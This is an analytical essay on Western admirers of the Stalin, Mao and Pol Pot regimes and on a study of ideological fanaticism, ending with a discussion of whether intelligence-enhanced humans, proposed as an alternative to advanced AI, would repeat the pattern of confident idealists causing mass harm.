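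Walter Duranty, the New York Times correspondent in Moscow, by contrast, seems to have known better. On 31 March 1933, he told readers in *Russians Hungry, But Not Starving* (Duranty, 1933) that there was no famine, only "widespread mortality from diseases due to malnutrition". But according to *Fudging the news* (Getty, 1991), a review of a biography of Duranty, he told people at the time, including a British diplomat, that the death toll could be as high as ten million.

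Duranty was trying to discredit Gareth Jones, a young Welsh journalist who had just reported a famine. Eugene Lyons, another Moscow correspondent, later confessed that he and his colleagues had "damned Jones as a liar" in roundabout phrases. According to Spartacus Educational's *Gareth Jones*, they were about to cover the trial of some British engineers and needed to stay friendly with the censors. These men had careers to protect in Moscow, so their reports are poor evidence of what sincere admirers believed, although those admirers relied on journalists like them.

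### How Jones and Muggeridge found the famine

Jones spoke Russian and was on his third visit. He answered Duranty in *Mr. Jones Replies* (Jones, 1933), where he said he had talked to hundreds of peasants, visited twenty villages and slept in peasants' cottages. He said he had also questioned twenty to thirty consuls and diplomats, journalists and technical experts who had been in the countryside, and peasants who had come to the towns for bread, and had read letters in which German settlers in Russia begged relatives abroad for help. Duranty had stressed that Jones saw no corpses. Jones replied that even in a famine people bury their dead and eat the dead animals.

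Malcolm Muggeridge of the Manchester Guardian had strongly supported the revolution before he went to Russia, according to Understanding Society's *Malcolm Muggeridge on the Holodomor* (2022). He travelled through the North Caucasus and Ukraine early in 1933 and kept his articles away from the censor. In *The Soviet and the Peasantry* (1933), he described peasants swollen from hunger and a family near Kiev who had eaten only potatoes and millet since August.

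He also described seeing soldiers guard a group of half-starved peasants on the station platform in Rostov at dawn. Later that day a guide drove him past new offices, a theatre and a factory, and he began to forget the peasants. When he asked weakly whether the town had bread, the guide said it had as much as anyone could eat.

Muggeridge's reports were not hard to find. Within days, the Press Association's *Starving Russians* summarized them for newspaper readers in New Zealand. The Webbs also had a witness in the family, since Muggeridge's wife was Beatrice Webb's niece.

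They also quoted William Henry Chamberlin, an American correspondent, on the apathy of the peasants. In May 1934 Chamberlin had published an account of the Ukrainian village of Zhuke, which Luciuk reprints in *Not Worthy*. When local officials chose which houses he visited, he met fairly contented Communists. Then he picked a house at random and found a fifteen-year-old girl whose mother and four siblings had died of hunger.

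### Sympathisers who came back critical

The philosopher Bertrand Russell went to prison in 1918 for writing against the First World War. He considered himself a Communist when he visited Russia in May 1920 with a British Labour delegation. He spent an hour with Lenin, who seemed to find the violence of poor peasants against richer ones amusing. In *The Practice and Theory of Bolshevism*, published that year, Russell still hoped for some form of communism, but he had come to distrust any creed that people held firmly enough to inflict widespread misery for it.

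The French novelist André Gide had publicly supported the Soviet Union for several years when he toured it in the summer of 1936. His hosts' lavish treatment made him uneasy because he could see how poor other people were. When he wanted to send Stalin a telegram of thanks, the translator would not accept it until he added a flattering title for Stalin. Friends urged him to delay his book because the Soviet Union was helping the Spanish republic against Franco. He published *Return from the U.S.S.R.* that November anyway, and much of the left denounced him.

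### Visitors to Mao's China

Simone de Beauvoir spent about six weeks in China in the autumn of 1955. She spoke no Chinese and depended heavily on interpreters and official material, and her book *The Long March* (1957) was largely admiring. The Great Leap Forward famine had not yet begun, so she can't be blamed for missing it. The American journalist Edgar Snow is harder to excuse, because he travelled in China for several months in 1960, when deaths were at their highest, and reported that he had seen no starving people. He had watched people starve there in 1929, so he knew what to look for, but officials decided where he could go.

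In 1974, eight years into the Cultural Revolution, a group from the Paris journal *Tel Quel* toured China. Philippe Sollers, its editor, was an enthusiastic Maoist. The critic Roland Barthes published a vague and polite article afterward. His private notebooks, which appeared in 2009, repeatedly record his boredom with his hosts' stock phrases and his frustration at never meeting anyone by chance. The visitors' published work was therefore an incomplete guide to their beliefs.

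Pierre Ryckmans, a Belgian scholar of Chinese art who wrote as Simon Leys, learned more about Mao's China from Hong Kong than visitors did on tours. He followed the Chinese press, partly through a newsletter compiled by a Jesuit priest, and talked to refugees. His book *The Chairman's New Clothes* (1971) described the Cultural Revolution as a power struggle disguised as a popular revolt. Many French admirers of Mao dismissed the book as American propaganda.

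### Caldwell and the Swedes in Cambodia

Malcolm Caldwell taught at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. Ezra (2009) traces Caldwell's writing on the Khmer Rouge in *Malcolm Caldwell*, a hostile but detailed essay. In May 1978, Caldwell argued in the Guardian that a refugee could be honest without being accurate, and that "responsible" refugees did not support the claims of massacre. He quoted Hu Nim, the Cambodian information minister, as an authority. The regime had executed Hu Nim at Tuol Sleng the year before, though Caldwell may well not have known this.

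That December Caldwell visited Cambodia with two American journalists, Elizabeth Becker and Richard Dudman. He noted in his diary that he couldn't tell whether some scenes were staged. On 22 December he discussed economics with Pol Pot and came back delighted. Early the next morning someone shot him dead in the guest house. Ezra blames Pol Pot, but the evidence doesn't establish who ordered the killing or why. SOAS's *I never met Malcolm Caldwell* (2016), by a researcher who was about to make a similar trip, suggests that Caldwell would have faced the facts had he lived. Becker, who argued with him on his last evening, insisted that he had not changed his mind.

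Four members of the Sweden–Kampuchea Friendship Association toured Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge in August 1978. Their president, Gunnar Bergström, was 27 and had become a Maoist after protesting against the American bombing of Cambodia. According to the Phnom Penh Post's *Democratic Kampuchea, through Maoist lenses*, the association thought reports of torture and murder were anti-communist propaganda and asked to visit so it could refute them. The hosts showed the Swedes rubber factories, efficient farms and smiling workers, and Bergström praised the regime when he returned home.

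François Ponchaud, a French priest, reached the opposite conclusion without going back to Cambodia. He had lived there from 1965 to 1975, spoke Khmer, and had at first welcomed the Khmer Rouge victory. After the new government expelled him, he interviewed refugees and compared their accounts with the regime's radio broadcasts. His book *Cambodia: Year Zero* came out in France in January 1977.

### The dispute over Chomsky and Herman

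In *Distortions at Fourth Hand* (June 1977), the linguist Noam Chomsky, a leading opponent of the Vietnam War, and the economist Edward Herman reviewed Ponchaud's book and two others on Cambodia for The Nation. They mainly argued that the American press exaggerated Communist crimes and ignored the damage done by American bombing.

Several of their examples were good. The Washington Post had printed photographs said to show forced labour in Cambodia that were probably posed in Thailand. In a review, the French journalist Jean Lacouture had attributed a Thai newspaper's statement to a Cambodian government newspaper. They called Ponchaud's book "serious and worth reading", though careless with quotations and numbers. They thought that refugees deserved a serious hearing, but that refugees also had an interest in telling Western and Thai interviewers about atrocities. They wrote that they did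 "not pretend to know where the truth lies".

But their scepticism was uneven. They praised a favourable book by George Hildebrand and Gareth Porter as carefully documented, although it drew on statements by the Cambodian government, which had a much stronger interest in lying than the refugees did. They cited specialists who put executions "at most in the thousands", and suggested that Cambodia might be more like France after its liberation in 1944 than like Nazi Germany. Heuveline's median estimate for the whole period is 1.09 million violent deaths. Many of those killings came after June 1977, but the specialists' figure was probably far too low even then.

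Ezra reports that Sophal Ear, a Cambodian-American political scientist, lists them among writers who "romanticised the Khmer revolution". Ezra also cites David Hawk, who documented the Khmer Rouge's crimes and says that Chomsky, Caldwell and others shifted the discussion from how to protest against the killing to whether refugees were exaggerating. Ponchaud objected to experts who rejected refugees' accounts despite having spoken to few refugees.

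Chomsky and Herman replied in later books that they had been writing about how the press used evidence, not defending the Khmer Rouge. In *After the Cataclysm* (1979) they acknowledged that the record of atrocities was substantial and gruesome. They also pointed out that newspapers gave far less coverage to the killings in East Timor, which Indonesia, an American ally, had invaded in 1975. This fairly answers the charge that they admired Pol Pot. Hawk's charge is harder to answer, because a writer can correctly fact-check a hostile newspaper and still leave readers doubting a true story.

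### Hollander's explanation

Paul Hollander, a sociologist who fled Hungary after the 1956 uprising, gave the best-known explanation in *Political Pilgrims* (1981). He argued that these intellectuals felt estranged from their own societies and projected their hopes onto distant ones. Their hosts then confirmed those hopes with flattery, comfort and carefully chosen sights.

*Fabianisme et communisme*, a French study, dates Beatrice Webb's change of view about the Soviet Union to September 1931, before she had seen the country and a month after Britain's Labour government collapsed during the Depression. The Webbs' tour can't have converted her, though it may have kept her from learning anything that would have changed her mind back.

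Hollander's two causes, estrangement and official hospitality, are much worse at explaining why some visitors praised a regime and others didn't. Russell and Gide were as estranged as anyone and were also official guests, but both criticized the Soviet regime. Jones was a guest of the Soviet authorities too, and they flew him from Rostov to Moscow in August 1930. He wrote to his parents that the Communists had been "remarkably kind" to him, but that their government was the most brutal in the world. A delegation of Danish Maoists visited Cambodia shortly before the Swedes did. According to the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line, the Danes were somewhat more critical, which led their party to revise its support.

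Critics have also questioned Hollander's motives and method. Kirkus Reviews called the tradition of intellectual discontent he described "largely his own creation". Reason accepted his evidence that intellectuals had been credulous but dismissed his psychological explanation, and suggested that they liked Marxism because it offered a consistent view of the world. That could explain why they became Marxists, but not necessarily why they praised Marxist regimes, since Russell criticised the Bolsheviks while still hoping for communism.

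Nobody has measured what share of intellectuals approved of these regimes. Hollander admitted that he had no statistics and thought the number who approved was fairly small, according to VoegelinView's *From Benito Mussolini to Hugo Chavez*, a review of his last book. The Wilson Center's *Showcasing the Great Experiment* says that thousands of Western writers, scientists and other professionals visited the Soviet Union between the wars. The famous admirers were a small part of that group, and we don't know what most of the others thought. So the record shows that education did not reliably protect people from being fooled, but it can't show that educated people were more easily fooled than anyone else.

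### Enemies, newspapers and friends

Opposition to fascism can't explain why Shaw and the Webbs first admired the Soviet Union, because their admiration began before Hitler took power in 1933, and Shaw had also defended Mussolini. It better explains why people later kept quiet about their doubts. The novelist Romain Rolland recorded doubts in the diary of his 1935 visit to Moscow and sealed it for fifty years, but he publicly attacked Gide for criticising the Soviet Union.

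The Vietnam War had a similar effect on Caldwell and Bergström. They had good reason to distrust American officials, who had concealed the early bombing of Cambodia. But Lacouture had opposed the war too, and he condemned the Khmer Rouge after reading Ponchaud.

Distrust of hostile newspapers was often reasonable. In the mid-1930s William Randolph Hearst's papers claimed that five to ten million Russians had starved in each of 1933 and 1934, and that as many would starve in the current year. JTA's *Black on White*, a column of the time, called this wild exaggeration, though it accepted that there had been a famine in 1932–33. Readers have little reason to believe a famine report from a newspaper that would print one whether or not there was a famine. The Manchester Guardian, however, had no such motive to invent a famine because, as Jones pointed out, it had been very sympathetic to the Soviet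 government. The admirers' mistake was to treat its reports, like Hearst's, as enemy propaganda.

Loyalty to a group probably made that mistake easier. A Swedish solidarity bulletin that Fahlgren reprints in *Mordet på Malcolm Caldwell* blamed Caldwell's death on opponents of the Cambodian government, as the government itself did. A member who doubted such claims risked losing friends and a cause he had spent years on.

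### How Bergström changed his mind

Bergström returned to Cambodia in 2008 and asked the regime's victims to forgive him. He told Inter Press Service that the delegation had been fooled by smiles, but most of all by "our own Maoist glasses". According to ScandAsia's *Gunnar Bergstrom*, he said that even in 1978 he had known the refugees could not all be lying, but had "quieted that voice". In the Phnom Penh Post's *KR guest returns, repenting*, he described "forbidden thoughts" that he had never told anyone. When the group accepted that something bad had happened, its members attributed it to the revolution being young.

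People who recant may reshape their memories, especially over thirty years. But Bergström's account is easier to believe because he admitted something more embarrassing than simply being tricked by the Khmer Rouge. Those who never recanted left no such account. Jan Myrdal, the best-known member of the delegation, kept defending the regime. The Webbs dropped the question mark from their subtitle, *A New Civilisation?*, for the second edition in 1937, during the Great Purge.

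The Documentation Center of Cambodia says that Bergström realised his mistake about a year after the tour, when he heard the stories of the thousands of refugees fleeing to Thailand. Refugees had been telling such stories since 1975, but by the time Bergström changed his mind, the Vietnamese had driven Pol Pot from Phnom Penh and he no longer had a revolution in power to defend.

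## Is the sincere idealist a danger distinct from the cruel, greedy or corrupted ruler?

Sidney and Beatrice Webb made excuses for the Soviet famine, though they gained nothing from it and had no taste for cruelty. A ruler's motives are harder to separate, because he may believe in his cause and also enjoy hurting people, want power for himself, or have changed for the worse after many years in power. These motives should show in how he reacts when a policy harms people, when an enemy surrenders, and when he has all the power he needs.

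| Source of atrocity | Evidence that a policy harms people | An enemy's surrender | Secure power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | No reason to stop, since the suffering is part of the appeal | Gives him a helpless victim | Leaves him freer to hurt people |
| Greed and ambition | He changes course if the policy costs him money or support | Usually enough, if the enemy pays or obeys | He needs to kill only to keep what he has |
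| Corruption by long power | He would once have listened, but no longer does | Counts for less the longer he rules | Makes him worse every year |
| Confident belief in a good cause | A reason to stop, unless he takes it as a sign of sabotage | Not enough, if his doctrine condemns people for what they are | Lets him begin the plan |

Real rulers mix these motives, but some come close to having only one. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo for profit, and his forces cut off workers' hands as a punishment. An international campaign did so much damage to his reputation that he handed the colony to the Belgian state in 1908, in return for money. The Mongols of the thirteenth century slaughtered whole cities but generally spared those that submitted at once and paid tribute, whereas kulaks could not save themselves by submitting or paying.

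An idealist should be easiest to tell from a ruler who only wants power once each feels safe, because the second could relax while the idealist finally has the means to carry out his plans. Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms just after he had beaten his rivals, and the Khmer Rouge began emptying Phnom Penh on the day they took it. This test works less well for the Great Purge, because Stalin never felt secure, and an ambitious ruler who always feels threatened may also never stop killing.

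Corruption by long years in power explains little about the atrocities of Lenin or Pol Pot. The Red Terror became official policy within a year of the Bolshevik revolution, and the Khmer Rouge started killing as soon as they won. Such corruption may explain more about Mao, who had led his party for some twenty years before the Great Leap Forward.

Idealism can also make a ruler safer. Unlike a sadist, an idealist has a reason to stop when he learns that people are suffering, and Nyerere did eventually let communal farming fade. An idealist can become as dangerous as Stalin only if something prevents such news from changing his mind.

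### What is ideological fanaticism?

David Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, offer an account of what that something is. They define ideological fanaticism by three characteristics:

- absolute certainty about both facts and morals
- a belief that everyone belongs either to a sacred "us" or to a "them" who are evil beyond hope of reform
- a readiness to do whatever victory requires, however violent.

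Each is a matter of degree, and they think the most dangerous fanatics score highly on all three. They imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs but adjusts them to the evidence, and so could change his mind. They also distinguish fanaticism from strong moral conviction. Martin Luther King held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

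Many idealists are not fanatics by this definition. Nyerere forced millions of people to move, but he did not treat any group as an evil "them". Many fanatics, including the Nazis, never aimed to help humanity as a whole. The study's figures therefore don't measure how dangerous it is to want a better life for everyone.

### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

Althaus and colleagues listed 116 events since 1800 in which deliberate mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. These events killed about 266 million people in total, 181 million (68 per cent) of them in the ten worst. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten. Of the other two, they attribute Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

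The eight include Stalin's and Mao's rule, the Second World War (split into three entries) and the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864. The rebellion's leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed he was Jesus's younger brother. He promised that his followers would share land and goods, and waged a holy war against the Chinese emperor in which more than twenty million people died. Utopian killing is therefore older than Marxist government, although the emperor's armies also did much of the killing.

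The paper then classified the events with more than 500,000 deaths by who did the killing and why. Fanatics caused 174 million of these 253 million deaths (69 per cent), and non-fanatics caused 40 million (16 per cent). The remaining 39 million presumably come from mixed or unclear cases. Totalitarian governments caused 60 per cent of the deaths and democracies less than 3 per cent.

These figures, like any list of notorious rulers, can't show how often fanatics kill, but we can infer something from them about how deadly fanatics are on average. If they were no deadlier than anyone else, they would have needed about 69 per cent of the world's power since 1800 to cause 69 per cent of the deaths, and they surely held much less. But a handful of regimes largely determine that average, so the typical fanatic may be far less dangerous.

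### How much depends on the coding?

Althaus and colleagues write that they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. Their count of eight depends partly on how they divide events. If they had treated the Second World War as one atrocity, six of the eight remaining entries would involve fanaticism and two smaller events would complete the list, so the total could be anything from six to eight. They also calculate that adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduce the count to seven.

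The study's standard for a "major driver" is a bigger problem. Fanaticism qualifies if it was among the handful of most important causes. The study also finds some fanaticism in its two exceptions, as colonial racism in the Congo and fervent nationalism in the First World War. But it says the pursuit of power was present in essentially all atrocities, so ambition might have qualified in all ten cases if it had been tested by the same standard. The study gives good reason to think that fanaticism contributed to most of the worst killing, but it doesn't show that it mattered more than ambition.

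The definition also makes part of the result inevitable, because anyone who organises a mass killing is willing to use brutal violence and so already meets one of the three conditions. In the discussion below *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a critic said it was circular to select deliberate killings and then find fanatics. A co-author replied that people also kill deliberately for strategy, resources or personal glory. That fairly answers the objection about how events were selected, but it doesn't address the overlap in the definition. The real finding is therefore about the other two conditions, certainty and hatred of an enemy, which a mass killer need not have.

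Fanaticism is also hard to separate from totalitarian government, since fanatics caused 138 million of the 153 million deaths under totalitarian governments. The paper argues that the fanaticism usually came first. Lenin, for example, was calling for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" as early as 1906. One reader instead blamed the destruction of accountability, because Stalin, Hitler and Mao all dismantled whatever allowed people to resist their decisions. The two explanations are compatible, since a ruler who is certain he is right sees little reason to let people stop him.

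### Why the Great Leap famine is missing

The study leaves out accidental famines because it examines what people with power desire for its own sake. It predicts that advanced technology will eventually end most hunger and disease, and that the desires of powerful people will then matter more. It excludes the Great Leap famine, which killed about 30 million people, and attributes it to "delusional agricultural theories". It also excludes the famines of British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, where colonial rule and a doctrine of leaving markets alone made natural droughts worse. It includes the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33, on the grounds that Stalin deliberately worsened it to crush independence movements.

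They don't apply this rule consistently. For Leopold's Congo, the Taiping Rebellion and a Muslim revolt in nineteenth-century China, they also count deaths from hunger and disease, because the records rarely separate these from killings. They estimate that violence directly caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese wars.

Political purges also contributed to the deaths in the Great Leap famine, so the famine was not simply an accident or the result of bad farming advice. He and Wu (2025) compared about 1,400 Chinese counties and found that purges had frightened local officials into exaggerating harvests and taking too much grain, which significantly raised the number of deaths. Mao had ordered purges of this kind and started another after the Lushan Conference, though he probably didn't want the peasants to die.

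The effect of including the famines is easy to calculate. The table takes 30 million deaths for each.

| Deaths counted | Share attributed to fanatics |
|---|---|
| As in the study | 69% |
| Plus the Great Leap famine, as fanatical | 72% |
| Plus the Great Leap famine, as non-fanatical error | 61% |
| Plus the Great Leap famine as fanatical and the Indian famines as non-fanatical | 65% |
| Plus both, as non-fanatical | 56% |

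Fanatics still account for most of the deaths in every row, so one author was right to tell critics that adding famines would not change the result much. Removing the Ukrainian famine's deaths, about 3.9 million, would lower the 69 per cent by only half a percentage point.

Including the Great Leap changes the explanation. ChinaFile ranks Mao's death toll well above Hitler's and Stalin's, mainly because of the Great Leap. Althaus and colleagues say that without hatred of an enemy there is no motive for mass harm, but that disaster, the largest under any of the three Communist projects, began without a wish to harm anyone. By leaving it out, they overstate the importance of hatred and understate that of confident error.

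The same author asked why anyone who counts famine deaths should not also count deaths from pandemics and old age. The famine under Mao differs from these because his government took the grain. A death that a ruler causes through reckless policy is neither murder nor a natural event, and confident idealists are especially likely to cause such deaths.

### Conquerors, anti-communists and liberals

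In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a reader objected that the Mongols needed no ideology. The reader argued that they wanted an empire and didn't think their enemies were evil, so abolishing fanaticism would have prevented Hitler but not Genghis Khan. A co-author replied that Genghis Khan may have believed Heaven had given him the right to rule the world. The reader answered that the early Mongol Empire was religiously tolerant.

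The reader has the stronger argument here. If a conqueror who believes in his own destiny counts as a fanatic, almost every conqueror does. But the Mongols show only that mass killing has other causes too, which the study accepts. Its data start in 1800, so they exclude the Mongols and most deaths in the Atlantic slave trade. An earlier starting date might give greed and conquest a larger share.

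The same reader thinks large inequalities of power are the real danger and ideology is secondary. The author pointed out that American dominance after 1990 coincided with relatively few wars between states. That is a good reply about states, but most victims of Stalin and Mao were their own subjects, who had no means of fighting back. Even this reader blamed ideology for the Great Purge, which he called "utterly useless and self-destructive".

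Indonesia is a harder case for anyone who connects fanaticism with communism. In 1965 and 1966 the army and civilian militias killed between 500,000 and a million people whom they accused of being communists or sympathisers. The United States encouraged the killings and provided intelligence support. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology raised the massacres and argued that a worldview that presents itself as rational and universal can be as dangerous as open zealotry.

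One author attributed the massacres in Indonesia to fanatical anti-communism and said that America's part in them violated liberal principles. A reader pointed out that Marxists also defend their record by saying that the killers betrayed the doctrine. The author replied that the cases differ, because American officials had to hide such operations from Congress, whereas concentrating power in one party is central to Leninism. This is a real difference, but it did little for the Indonesians, who could not vote in American elections. The killing fits the definition of fanaticism, since belonging to a hated group was enough to condemn someone. It also shows that people can become fanatical in opposing a utopia even if they have none of their own.

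The Indian famines are better evidence for the student's wider point. British officials who trusted markets to feed people had no class of enemies to exterminate, but their confidence in this respectable economic doctrine helped to let millions starve before they eventually drew up the Famine Codes. Certainty can evidently lead to deaths on this scale without hatred, at least when the hungry can't remove their government.

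Another reader warned that concern for the distant future could itself produce fanatics, because a nearly infinite benefit seems to justify any means. The authors agree this is a risk and say the effective altruism movement, to which much of their audience belongs, could become fanatical too.

### Were the idealists also cruel?

Cruelty and fanaticism often occur in the same person. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) studied rulers with four "dark" traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Hitler had a film made of the agonising executions of men who had plotted against him, and according to his minister Albert Speer he watched it again and again. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture. The claim that Mao enjoyed watching torture rests on a biography by Jung Chang and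 Jon Halliday, whose use of evidence many China scholars have criticised.

The 2026 study concludes that leaders of fanatical movements "almost always" have such traits to a high degree, and gives Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot as examples. If so, it is hard to tell from these leaders' records whether belief or personality caused the harm, because nearly all of them had both.

The connection may look closer than it is. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians probably notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. Much of the evidence for these traits also comes from the atrocities the traits are supposed to explain. The evidence on Stalin is better than most, since his comrades distrusted him well before 1917. Definitions can add to the confusion. Effective Thesis' *Reducing Risks from Malevolent Actors* gives a proposed definition of the common core of dark traits that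 includes "beliefs that serve as justifications" for harming others. By that definition, a man's ideology could itself count as a symptom of bad character.

A dark personality doesn't rule out sincere belief. *What is malevolence?* points out that Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism, and that narcissists often believe their own story. A narcissistic idealist may sincerely think that he alone can save the world and that his critics are stupid or immoral. His vanity then leads him to dismiss criticism of his plan.

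Not all fanatics have dark traits. The 2026 study describes many followers as ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Duch had been a generous teacher before he ran the S-21 prison.

### Did good intentions alone ever do the damage?

None of the three projects is a case of atrocity caused by idealism alone. Cambodia is the furthest from one, because fear of Vietnam and hatred of other races drove so much of the killing. Stalin's purges cannot be blamed only on his ideals, because he was also cruel and ambitious.

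Lenin comes closer to being a sincere idealist without those other traits. He is not on Althaus and Baumann's main list of malevolent dictators, he showed little interest in personal luxury, and he seems to have wanted power mostly for his programme. He still ordered hangings and approved terror. But he had marked out whole classes as enemies before he took office, so his record is evidence of what good intentions can do when combined with a doctrine of hatred.

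The first year of the Great Leap may be the closest case to an atrocity caused by sincere idealism rather than cruelty, greed or corruption. Mao wanted the peasants to be rich and had no motive for starving them. A merely greedy or ambitious ruler would have had less reason to reorganise the whole countryside at once, and a cautious idealist would have tried the communes in a few districts first. Even so, Mao had silenced many critics and humiliated his more cautious planners before the Leap began.

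## Would enhanced human minds acting on their own values repeat the pattern?

Mao was capable but badly wrong about farming. A far cleverer ruler with the same intentions might have seen the famine coming, or might only have found better arguments for carrying on. This matters because some people who fear advanced AI want to raise human intelligence before anyone builds it.

An enhanced mind is a human mind, or one derived from a human, deliberately made far more intelligent than ordinary people. Nobody has observed one, so any conclusion about such minds drawn from Lenin, Stalin and Mao is an argument by analogy, and it may fail in ways nobody can check yet.

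### Why raise human intelligence first?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they argue that the alignment problem, building an AI whose aims are safe for humanity, is solvable but too hard for today's researchers, who, like alchemists, can't reliably tell real knowledge from a theory that merely feels right. They think an AI able to solve it for them would already be clever enough to be dangerous.

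Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced humans would be safer than AI because they would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein might also notice when they were rationalising, and stop being overconfident. They therefore expect no major "human alignment" problem, provided that these people are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. They concede that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. They also insist that AI development has to stop first, since even enhanced researchers might need decades.

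Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, argues more broadly in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that raising human intelligence would probably make AI safer. He reasons that making everyone less intelligent would not make AI safer, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the best one. He adds that a world where millions of geniuses were already curing diseases would have less reason to take risks with AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2025), he collects reasons why amplification might backfire, without endorsing them all. One is that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so a sudden rise in intelligence could weaken society's control over dangerous research.

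Benson-Tilsen is considering gains of 30 to 50 IQ points. On the usual scale, an average person who gained 50 points would score 150, a level about one person in 2,300 reaches now. Only people who started near the top would become cleverer than anyone alive today. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Beren Millidge considers a much stronger version, in which repeated embryo selection might push IQs above 300. He thinks neuroscience would need huge advances before anyone had as much control over such minds as developers already have over AI systems.

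Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems, which leaves out kindness. In principle the definition includes wisdom and good judgement, but in practice it means IQ, because IQ is easy to measure. He compares the danger of enhancement to that of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

The advocates disagree about who should become more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares want to start with altruists, and *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on their site, suggests that people have a chance of telling who is kind and who is "somewhat sociopathic". Benson-Tilsen assumes open access, because he thinks reserving the technology for good people would be unworkable and cause justified conflict. Screening might have kept out Stalin, whom his comrades distrusted early on, but could easily have let in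 the young Lenin or Duch, who had been a generous teacher.

Benson-Tilsen expects the most practical method to be selecting or editing the genes of future children. A commenter on *New cause area*, his 2026 restatement of the proposal, objected that AI may well arrive before those children grow up.

### What would people want if they knew more?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. In another sense Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. A person's extrapolated values are what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be.

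That last condition can affect a decision to kill as well as a choice of box. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of what Fred really wants.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out such values for everyone alive and act on them where they agree. His proposal uncomfortably resembles Lenin's claim that his party knew the workers' true interests. Both start from the idea that people can be mistaken about their own wishes, as Fred plainly is in the diamond example.

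In Yudkowsky's design, by contrast, an AI with detailed knowledge of each person's mind would work out the answer, and its programmers would have no larger vote than anyone else. The AI would need much more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. If its predictions became too uncertain, it would ask for help or shut down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky soon doubted whether to build in all of these voting rules from the start, because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

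He warned people against doing the same to one another. He wrote that humans are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering with other people's lives for their own good. A helpful person should therefore go no further than a friend would readily agree to. He added that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests.

Nobody has built the careful procedure for working out what humanity would want on reflection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only to someone extremely confident they can align an AI with a complicated goal. Until it exists, an enhanced person who tries to do what humanity would want on reflection has only a private opinion of what that is, just as Lenin had only a private opinion of what the workers would want.

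### The argument from history

The reasons for expecting enhanced people to repeat the pattern can be set out as an argument:

1. Enhanced people may still deceive themselves and feel certain that they are morally right.
2. One of them, or a small group, may gain overwhelming power.
3. Other people may be unable to correct them.
4. If all this happens, a sincere mistake can go on doing harm for as long as the person who made it believes in it.

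*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that enhanced human minds would entirely avoid the problems of aligning and controlling AI. That can't be right as it stands. Having a human mind may rule out some very strange goals, but Stalin had one, and he still pursued goals that led him to send people to labor camps.

### Would they still deceive themselves?

Benson-Tilsen grants that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks there are limits. People easily dismiss a danger that is abstract or twenty years away, but hardly anyone jumps off a roof sincerely believing he can fly. Understanding makes more dangers feel real. Someone who knows how HIV spreads will recoil from a used needle even though he can't see the virus. An enhanced ruler might recoil from an inflated harvest report in the same way, because he would see at once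 how it would harm the villages.

But people fear the needle because it is about to go into their own arm. Mao was never going to starve. A ruler's mistakes mostly harm people he doesn't meet, and he can think about that harm as abstractly as he likes.

Seeing the need for caution may also not have required more intelligence. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun saw it with ordinary human brains, and Mao humiliated them for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on control and AI, reports hearing the suggestion that perhaps the communists just needed better AIs. Better forecasts would have shown Mao how much grain there was, but they would have helped only if he had been willing to hear it from someone who disagreed with him.

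A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay argued that judgement about what matters may depend surprisingly little on intelligence, since millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. This is weak evidence, because clever people may have considered the question and disagreed, or may prefer other work. Still, it suggests that raising IQ is an indirect way to improve judgement.

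Intelligence also helps people defend what they already believe. Bukharin found a grand historical purpose in his own execution. An enhanced person would probably make far fewer mistakes that a single harvest could expose, such as sowing wheat too thickly. But he could fool himself much more easily about questions that take decades to answer, such as whether a sacrifice now will make people's grandchildren happy.

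### Would they gain overwhelming power?

An extra fifty IQ points would not by themselves give anyone control of a state. Lenin and Mao won power through disciplined parties and civil wars, and enhanced people would start without a party or an army. If the technology were open to everyone, any enhanced person who tried to take power would also face many others who were just as intelligent.

If one enhanced person in a hundred would seize power given the chance, a group of a thousand would include about ten who would try. Open access to enhancement therefore makes it almost certain that dangerous people will gain new abilities, but it also gives each of them about 990 capable opponents. Whether those opponents can stop them depends on how much one person can do before the others react.

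Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. This would put a small group closest to the most powerful technology in the world, and that group could become dangerous without an army.

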